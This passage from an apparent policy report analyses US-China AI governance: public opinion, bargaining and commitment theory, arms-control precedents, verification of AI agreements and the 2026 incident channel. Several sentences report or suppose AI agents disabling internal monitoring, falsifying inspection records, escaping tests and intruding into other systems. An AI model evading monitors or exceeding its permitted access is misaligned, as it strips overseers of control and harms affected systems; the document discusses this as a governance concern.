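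Toscano and Stone also showed people statements by public figures without saying who had made them, so loyalty to a speaker could not affect the answers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment". Only 35% agreed with a statement by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, about cutting red tape to help American companies win, but only 21% disagreed. Many voters evidently have no firm view on the case for moving fast, and some may want both faster progress and stricter rules.

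People can also want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it. In February, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In October, the same percentages of each party wanted more regulation. Unless opinion changed a great deal between the two surveys, nearly half of Democrats and over a fifth of Republicans must hold both views. Those views are consistent if they want someone else to regulate AI. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts from outside both government and the industry to do so, whereas Trump claims that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail.

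### What people choose when they have to choose

People can tell a pollster they want more regulation without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between proposals instead. In their December 2025 experiment, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, would be written by governments or technology firms, and would apply nationally or internationally. The experiment varied these features at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

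People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. There were important differences between countries. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance, and people preferred national rules. Americans strongly preferred safety and preferred governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules.

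Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that government policy is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want, and that the American approach fits public preferences worst. Their case is convincing that citizens prioritize safety, but weaker on who should write the rules, where the preference was small. Their proposals also did not mention costs. An American who prefers safety in the abstract might choose differently if told that a rule would delay a medical product by a year or help China catch up.

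Neither trust in government nor left-right ideology predicted whether people supported regulation. People who thought AI was risky or knew more about it were more supportive. So the public can want AI rules without trusting its leaders. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching public preferences will last longer and that companies and citizens are more likely to comply with them, but their experiment did not test either claim.

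### Does public opinion change policy?

The fight over state AI laws gives mixed evidence on whether public opinion matters. In three polls in 2025, the Institute for Family Studies found that people in both parties overwhelmingly opposed stopping states from regulating AI. The Senate's rejection of a ban on state rules that July was in line with public opinion, but Trump's December order against state laws went against it. The Senate may not have been responding to voters, since state officials of both parties also objected to the ban. Trump's order is clearer evidence that a president can act against a majority when he doesn't need a vote in Congress.

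Trump has also resisted pressure to slow AI down. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That month Trump rejected calls for new safety rules, then settled for a voluntary accord. Public worry may have contributed to the accord, but the companies' own warnings and the attack on Hugging Face were more immediate reasons.

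European leaders have also had room to ignore public opinion. About seven in ten Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI in 2025, but Friedrich Merz campaigned to exempt German industry from some of its rules. People who trust the EU may be happy with such exemptions, but public distrust of the EU can hardly have motivated Merz.

Voters had more direct influence over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict their construction, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that the industry lost all but one. Some of Ohio's 21 measures banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, in towns such as Piqua, Urbana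 and Upper Sandusky, banned all data centres. Trump had attacked opponents of data centres in September, but those three towns are in counties he won easily in 2024, so his influence over his supporters clearly has limits when they expect a project to affect their own town.

These votes did not measure public concern about AI safety. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger about utility bills and pollution, while Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concern about local control. A voter could oppose a noisy building next door without worrying about humans losing control of AI. The measures also probably reached the ballot in places where opposition was already strong, so the results are weak evidence about the average American town, although a Bowling Green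 State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

It is also unclear whether the issue decided any national race. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". But Republicans did badly in many places that day, and the Iran war was unpopular. The local bans may also do little to slow frontier AI, because a company refused permission in one town can build in another.

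Events can change opinion without leaders' influence. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The most likely reason is ChatGPT's release between the two surveys, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out others. Republican officials moved towards regulation while a Democrat was president, the opposite of what we would expect from party loyalty.

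Later events have had less visible effects on public opinion. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and the AP-NORC figure in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, was almost the same. The pollsters asked slightly different questions, so comparing their figures could miss a small change. Politicians reacted more than the public did. Trump's advisers began work on a testing scheme only after Claude Mythos appeared, although most Americans had wanted more regulation for months.

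## Why do rival leaders doubt each other's promises?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but a president who agreed with them would still have to consider what China would do if the United States slowed down. Xi would have the same concern about the United States. Both leaders might refuse to slow down first, even if they would prefer that everyone slow down.

Political scientists have studied this difficulty mainly in connection with war. War destroys lives and money, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why sensible leaders may still fail to reach one. One is that they disagree about who is stronger and have a motive to bluff. In 1904 Russia would not compromise with Japan because its leaders thought Japan would never dare to attack, and Japan could not prove its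 strength without giving away its plans. The other is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a deal that either side may later gain by breaking and that nobody can enforce.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by punishing cheats, but that does not work here because the gunslinger who was cheated would be dead.

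States face the same problem when attacking first gives them a large enough advantage. Suppose a state wins a war with probability p₁ if it attacks and p₂ if it waits to be attacked. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to the two sides, measured as shares of whatever they are fighting over. No peace is stable if

p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars, and thinks shifts in power matter more often. A rising state cannot credibly promise to limit its demands once it is strong, so a declining rival may prefer to fight early. The declining state fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if nobody ever attacked it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more.

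*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to AI far beyond human ability, and argues that there is a significant risk that one state would attack before another could build it. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a state also has to weigh its expected loss of power against the harm of war, and a war between nuclear powers would do more harm than almost any loss of influence. The country behind in AI is more likely to refuse to slow down than to attack, because slowing down could lock in its rival's lead and force it to live on that rival's terms.

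Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are also commitment problems, although some people think a bargain is impossible in these cases because only one country can win. Two countries could agree in advance to share the benefits of very advanced AI, for example, but whichever built it first might keep them.

### How much trust does a deal need?

In a simple game that models the problem, two states each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are ratings of how good each outcome is for each state, based on both safety and power.

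| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A state that slows gets | 4 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that the rival keeps its promise to slow down. Slowing is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing is better only if 4q is more than 2 + q, which means q must be more than two-thirds. If the rival has a 60% chance of keeping its promise, it will probably slow down, but racing is still the better choice.

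In this version neither state wants to cheat a partner who keeps the deal, because it would get 3 by cheating and 4 by cooperating. Each would race only out of fear that the other will. Fearon calls this kind of game a "stag hunt" and does not count it as a commitment problem. He thinks two states could easily solve it by talking.

That may be too optimistic if the leaders who negotiate a deal will not be the ones who carry it out. Fearon's models assume that a state's motives never change, but a new leader may have different ones. Suppose the present leader would keep the promise with probability 0.9 and a successor with probability 0.4, and each is equally likely to be in office when it matters. The probability that the state keeps its promise is then 0.65. Slowing is now worth 2.60 to the other side and racing 2.65, so the deal fails, even though the two leaders who negotiated it trust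 each other almost completely. It would have held if the present leader's chance of staying had been about 54% instead of 50%.

Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, can make the deal hold. Suppose inspectors catch cheating early enough for the other side to resume racing before it falls far behind. Being cheated might then be worth 1.5 instead of 0. Slowing would be worth 4q + 1.5(1 − q), and the required reliability would fall from two-thirds to one-third. The deal would hold easily at 0.65, and even if the less reliable successor were certain to take over.

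But suppose racing alone were worth 5, because a short lead in AI brought lasting dominance. Each state would then get more by racing even if it were certain its rival would slow down, so trust could not save the agreement. This is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. Raising the cheated side's payoff to 1.5 would not help, because the cheater would still get 5. Inspectors would have to catch cheating early enough to bring the cheater's payoff below 4.

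The value of racing alone is the most important number in the game, and people disagree about it. Those who expect AI to speed up its own development will value a lead of a few months highly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI, should value it much less. A leader who takes loss of control seriously also has reason to value racing alone less, because there is little point in being first to build something nobody can control. Persuading a rival that the danger is real could therefore help an agreement more than persuading it that you are honest.

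### Does breaking a promise hurt a leader at home?

Leaders can make their promises more believable by arranging to suffer if they break them. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, either of whom can raise the stakes, go to war or give way at any point. Giving way brings "audience costs", a loss of support at home that grows the longer the dispute is public. A leader who is bluffing has good reason to give way early, so one who carries on is probably serious.

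Fearon's theory is about threats. By analogy, a president who had publicly promised to limit AI would lose support by breaking that promise, but voters may forgive this more readily than backing down from a threat, particularly if he says the other side cheated first.

The evidence is also mixed for threats. According to Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Michael Tomz found that audience costs were larger when a country backed down after fighting had begun, but not when a leader had made a show of force beforehand. Trager takes this as a sign that Fearon's model does not describe real crises very well, because leaders in the model raise their own audience costs step by step. If that is right, a president cannot make a promise about AI much more believable by repeating it at rallies.

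Party loyalty also makes a leader's promises harder to trust. Barber and Pope found that many of Trump's supporters adopted whichever position they thought he held. A president with supporters like that can break a promise and still keep the support of many of them.

Scholars have usually thought that democratic leaders can make more believable promises because voters can remove them. *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that this view underestimates how far other people can hold a dictator to account. Their ability to do so depends on whether groups at home can and will act together to punish the leader, and on whether they disapprove of backing down. In China, those groups would be senior party officials and generals. They may well care about national humiliation, but an American negotiator would find it hard to tell whether any of them could act against Xi, so the possibility of punishment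 does little to make his promises more believable.

Leaders also consider how long a deal will last. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) notes that a country may accept a large audience cost for backing down today only if it expects the peace to be stable. Similarly, a president might accept accusations of giving up America's lead, but only if he expected China's restraint to last.

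### Do promises survive a change of leader?

Democracies change leaders often, but this does not seem to make them less reliable allies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They recorded when a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader, and whether the state then broke the alliance before its agreed end. Such changes were associated with breaking alliances early in non-democracies, but had no effect in democracies.

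*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended earlier work to voting at the United Nations, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were again at least as consistent as other states, except in trade, where a new leader with different supporters tended to change policy in democracies and non-democracies alike.

*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) gives two explanations. A democratic leader needs the support of about half the voters, so the groups behind two successive leaders usually overlap. Legislatures, courts and officials can also block or slow policy changes. For instance, Trump often attacked NATO in his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States remained a member. Congress also stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia.

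An agreement on AI might not benefit from this stability. In his first term, Trump also left the Paris climate accord and the nuclear deal with Iran, neither of which the Senate had approved as a treaty. A president who wanted a quick agreement with China would probably avoid the Senate too, and the next president could drop the agreement as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The exception for trade is also worrying because trade deals, as Mattes points out, have obvious winners and losers at home, and limits on AI would too. Chipmakers, AI laboratories and investors would have reason to lobby a new president for a way out.

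Democracies may also look reliable partly because they are careful about what they sign. If they avoid promises that a later government would want to break, their record reflects their choice of agreements as well as their good faith, and it would be weaker evidence that they would keep an ambitious agreement on a new technology. Mattes herself worries that democracies will become less reliable as politics becomes more polarised, because new leaders may undo policies just because the other party made them.

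The alliance findings suggest that China's promises would be fairly steady under Xi and much harder to predict after him. An American negotiator has little idea who will succeed him, when, or with whose support.

A change of leader can also help. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models a world in which other states punish the leader who cheated, rather than the country, by refusing to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader if they can do so easily, and a successor can start afresh. This gives democratic leaders a stronger motive to keep their word, although it would have less effect on a president who cannot run again and hardly any on a leader whom the public cannot remove.

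### Can hawks make peace more easily?

Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, opened relations with communist China in 1972. The usual lesson is that hawks, leaders known for being tough on foreign rivals, can make concessions that would get a dove accused of weakness or naivety. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea with survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed at home to start a reconciliation.

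Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can make peace too, but have to make larger concessions at home to do so. A hawkish president would sign an arms treaty only if the rival was likely to comply, but a dove might want to cut weapons anyway, so a dove's signature does not show senators that the deal is safe. Senators therefore look to a colleague who knows the subject and is more hawkish than they are. The president can win that colleague's endorsement with concessions, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is informative even when everyone knows about the concessions, because the colleague would have demanded larger ones for a dangerous deal.

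They compared two pairs of nuclear treaties with Moscow, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | What the president gave at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and bomber, which his team wanted anyway | Approved 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Jimmy Carter, Democrat | An increase in defence spending of about 4% | Withdrawn in 1980 |
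| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Very little | Approved with no votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Barack Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | Approved 71–26 |

Carter came close to winning Senate approval for the SALT II treaty. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, had asked for military spending to rise by 4 to 5% and seemed to be leaning towards supporting the treaty. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and hardly anyone in the Senate still believed that the cuts were safe.

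The comparison covers only four treaties, and the paired cases were not identical. Russia had invaded Georgia two years before the vote on New START, and the treaty set up new inspections that senators could dispute. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate a senator's honest doubts from a wish to deny the other party's president a success. Across all the major arms treaties since 1945, the Senate approved those signed by Democrats at about the same rate as those signed by Republicans, though usually by smaller margins.

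Trump looks like the hawk on AI. He has called worries about AI a conspiracy, so few Republicans would suspect him of wanting to slow it down for its own sake. If he signed a deal with China, they would have some reason to think it was safe for America. A Democrat might have to win their votes by, say, increasing funding for military AI, which would defeat part of the deal's purpose. But Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument fits arms control partly because few interest groups lobby on it. AI companies lobby heavily, and a president of either party would have to contend with them as well as the Senate.

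*To Agree or Not to Agree*, an article in *International Security*, questions scholars' emphasis on the advantages of hawks. A rival also has to believe the hawk's promises. Beijing might think Trump could persuade Republicans to accept an agreement and still doubt that he would keep it.

### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that rivals could become less safe if they knew more about each other's AI. In its model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

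The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's ability is drawn at random from a range whose upper limit is μ. If μ is high, ability mostly decides the race, but if it is low, a team can overtake a better one by taking fewer safety precautions. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone.

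When nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Putting numbers into this formula and those for the other two cases gives these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
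| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that does not know where it stands gains only a little from skipping precautions, because doing so will probably not decide the race. But if everyone knows that the second team is close behind, the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own ability, weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful.

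In the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot, the teams are safer if they know everything than if each knows only about itself, so full information is not always the worst case. Enmity raises the risk in all three cases, and leaders can influence it. A president who describes a Chinese success in AI as a catastrophe, or a Chinese leader who talks that way about an American one, gives companies a reason to skimp on safety.

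The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that safety work always slows a team down, that a single race decides everything, and that the teams cannot make or enforce a deal. Real developers can also no longer be completely ignorant of each other, because they already learn a good deal from published test scores and from using each other's products.

Even so, the model is a useful warning for anyone designing an agreement. Knowing how capable a rival is raises the danger, whereas a deal depends on knowing whether the rival is keeping its promise. An inspector could easily reveal both. If American inspectors found that a Chinese laboratory was obeying the limits but was only a month behind, the visit might increase both trust in Beijing's word and the pressure to race. It would be safer for inspectors to report only whether a laboratory had stayed within the limits. Armstrong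 and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### How could anyone check an AI agreement?

AI models are harder for inspectors to count than missiles, because a model can be copied onto a few disks. Most proposals for inspection therefore concentrate on the computers. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are made by very few companies and housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

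*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how a government could confirm where a rival's AI chips are, that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Some methods for each of these checks would work with existing technology if governments allowed enough access.

| What to check | What is possible now | What is missing |
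|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, site visits, satellite images and electricity use | A reliable count of smuggled chips and small hidden sites |
| What known chips are doing | Resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and checks of computing records | Tamper-proof chips that report their own use without exposing secrets |
| Whether test results are genuine | Outside testers who run or repeat the tests | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, and tests that models cannot recognise |

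Of these tasks, locating chips is the easiest when they are in new data centres and the hardest when they have already been sold. The suspected diversion of Nvidia chips through Megaspeed shows that paperwork is weak evidence of where chips are. A country that joined an agreement would have to declare the chips it already had, and its rival would have no complete list to check the declaration against.

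It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. Traditional training links thousands of chips closely for weeks, which leaves a recognisable pattern of network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a small part of a recorded job to check the record. But in much recent training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which can look from outside like ordinary use by customers. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a computing limit that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year.

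Safety tests require the deepest access. METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack show that outsiders can learn a lot about AI agents quickly, but OpenAI had invited them and the attack was already public. Anthropic also let METR see internal data, but kept much of it out of the published study. If an American company is this careful about what its rivals might learn, neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to let the other's inspectors read its labs' code.

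The arms treaties suggest that leaders sometimes accept weak verification. The Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own and relied on one from an older treaty. Senator John Kerry called this a "gaping hole", but the Senate approved the treaty anyway, because relations with Russia were good and senators trusted Bush on defence. Relations between Washington and Beijing are much worse, so an agreement on AI would need stronger checks, but each side is also less willing to accept inspections by the other.

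Detecting cheating quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately. In the game of slowing or racing, verification helped because the cheated side found out early. The faster models improve, the more a state gains from each month it hides a training programme. But inspectors who rush will sometimes accuse an innocent state, and a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

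Governments would also have to install some of these checks in advance, since nobody can add tamper-proof parts to millions of chips during a crisis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the question of whether highly capable AI could defeat the checks altogether. OpenAI's agents have already disabled monitoring inside the company. A model that can do that might also be able to falsify the records an inspector relies on. That is a good reason to keep some checks that do not depend on software, such as counting chips by hand and measuring the electricity entering the building.

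## What have American and Chinese leaders agreed on AI?

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. None of the AI agreements they have announced limits what either country may build, so none needs inspectors. The two governments have usually published separate accounts of their meetings, which differ.

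| Meeting | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Talks to address the risks of advanced AI | Talks on AI, as one of several fields for cooperation |
| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive discussion, with a complaint about China's misuse of AI | A constructive discussion, with a complaint about US restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement at first, only remarks in interviews | An agreement to start government talks |
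| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |

### Biden and Xi, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists AI alongside climate change as a field in which the two countries have common interests. Xi also complained that American export controls were meant to contain China. So from the start, Beijing wanted to discuss its access to the technology as well as the dangers that Washington wanted to talk about.

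American and Chinese officials met only once under Biden to discuss AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry brought officials from the science ministry, the state planning body and the internet regulator, among others. The two sides issued no joint statement and began no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

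Neither government called the Geneva talks a failure, but each publicly blamed the other for the tension. American officials raised China's misuse of AI without giving details. Chinese officials objected to "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

Outside analysts put more of the blame on who attended, though they disagree about the American team. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither side sent institutions with both the skill to test frontier models and authority over them. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, so they may have seemed like experts compared with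 diplomats, but neither ran a body that tested models.

Biden and Xi made the most specific promise at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that military AI required prudence, but did not say what that would rule out.

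The nuclear promise required little new from the United States, which had already made a similar one on its own in 2022. China's armed forces had not, Paul Scharre of CNAS said in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024). He called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". The promise rules out a system that would launch missiles automatically, but it covers only the decision to launch. A president could still rely on AI to analyse radar data and detect attacks, and launching missiles because of a false alarm from AI would not break the promise.

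### The talks lapse and restart

Trump's team did not continue the talks. A Biden official urged the team to do so during the transition, but found it "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Asia Society instead blames Biden for staffing the talks with generalists from the White House and the State Department. That staffing may explain why no agency fought to keep the talks going. But Trump did not restart them for more than a year, though he could have done so with one instruction.

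On 19 May 2026, after Trump's state visit to China that month, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Before the visit, the two governments had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had alarmed American officials in April, and it also alarmed Beijing.

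Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed this only loosely, in interviews that Geopolitechs quotes. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. That aim is narrower than preventing loss of control and easier to share, because neither government wants terrorists to have such models.

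The first talks took place in September, days before Xi came to Washington. They were led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations between the two countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, had expected the talks to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", much as each side had described the Geneva talks.

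Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations has an advantage because Bessent has the president's confidence and already knows his Chinese counterpart. But Asia Society points out that the Treasury has little experience with AI policy and that Bessent's staff is small. A dispute over tariffs could also stop the AI talks, and either side could try to trade cooperation on safety for concessions on chips.

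### What they agreed in Washington

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September 2026. The American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not sign a formal AI agreement, and American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*. China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

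*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on AI, which are nearly identical. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November" and the Chinese government "in November". They also differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, as did its state news agency, Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Guo was still saying "AI" on 28 September. Xi may only have agreed not to object to the American term.

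Researchers use the term "superintelligence" much more narrowly than the US government does, which could matter if the United States and China ever write binding rules. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident could argue that it had no duty to report the incident because the model involved was not superintelligent.

### Shenzhen and the military promise

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

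Bessent gave the more specific account, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But he described that promise in two ways in the same interview, which AsiaOne quotes. One was that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

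The difference between the two versions is large. If a general ordered an attack by a thousand drones that choose their own targets, the order would satisfy the second version, but the drones would violate the first. The American strikes on Iran in 2026 would also have satisfied the second version, despite AI's role in targeting. Since Bessent repeated the word "major", this weaker version is probably closer to what the American side thinks it agreed to.

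If China accepts even that version, the promise goes further than the one in Lima, because it also covers conventional weapons. It does not seem to extend to Russia, though Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi that day for a three-way summit. The three leaders declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, does not list AI among the other subjects they agreed on, which were reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts.

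It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that does not replace a meeting of officials who can compare testing methods. Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trump told Fox News that he expects Xi to come, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). Their pending business is mostly trade, including the tariff truce and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. They may also discuss AI, but neither government has promised a new agreement on it.

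### How would the incident channel work?

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two countries have agreed on, but also the least finished. Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But the governments have not said publicly how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

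The main argument for a channel is that one side could mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might retaliate. A prompt call from Washington could keep the accident from becoming a conflict. The Center for International Security and Strategy, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that deep mistrust makes such misreadings more likely.

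Before that call could happen, the company would have to notice what its agents were doing and tell the US government. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and no general federal law requires American developers to report such incidents. A line between governments will therefore be of little use unless each government can also communicate quickly with its own companies.

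An official would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Some cases are harder than others:

| Incident | Reason to send a warning | Reason a government might not |
|---|---|---|
| American agents enter a Chinese government system | China might think it is under attack | The company may notice too late |
| American agents attack another American company | Chinese developers could face the same problem | No Chinese system is affected |
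| Criminals use a downloadable Chinese model to hack hospitals in several countries | The attack may spread | The Chinese developer may not know about it |
| A company loses control of a model during a test but contains it | The method of escape may work elsewhere | The warning would reveal what the model can do |

If the two sides report only damage to each other's systems, they will learn about few incidents and get little early notice. Reporting every failed test will give away secrets, and both sides may start to ignore the warnings. A sensible start would be to require a warning whenever an agent enters a system in the other country without permission. That rule is easy to apply and covers the cases most likely to look like an attack.

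It is also hard to say which agency in each country should be the other's point of contact. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models, but it can't order a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more authority, but Chinese officials would be wary of exchanging information with an agency that spies on them. China has a similar problem because several ministries, the security services and the armed forces share responsibility for AI. Asia Society, which describes these difficulties, concludes that Beijing also has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

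The person who receives a warning also has to believe it. A government that had deliberately hacked a rival could blame a runaway agent. The sender could make an honest warning more convincing by including technical evidence, such as records of the agents' actions, but those records might expose how the model works. A warning about an unfixed software flaw could also help the recipient's hackers.

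### What military hotlines suggest

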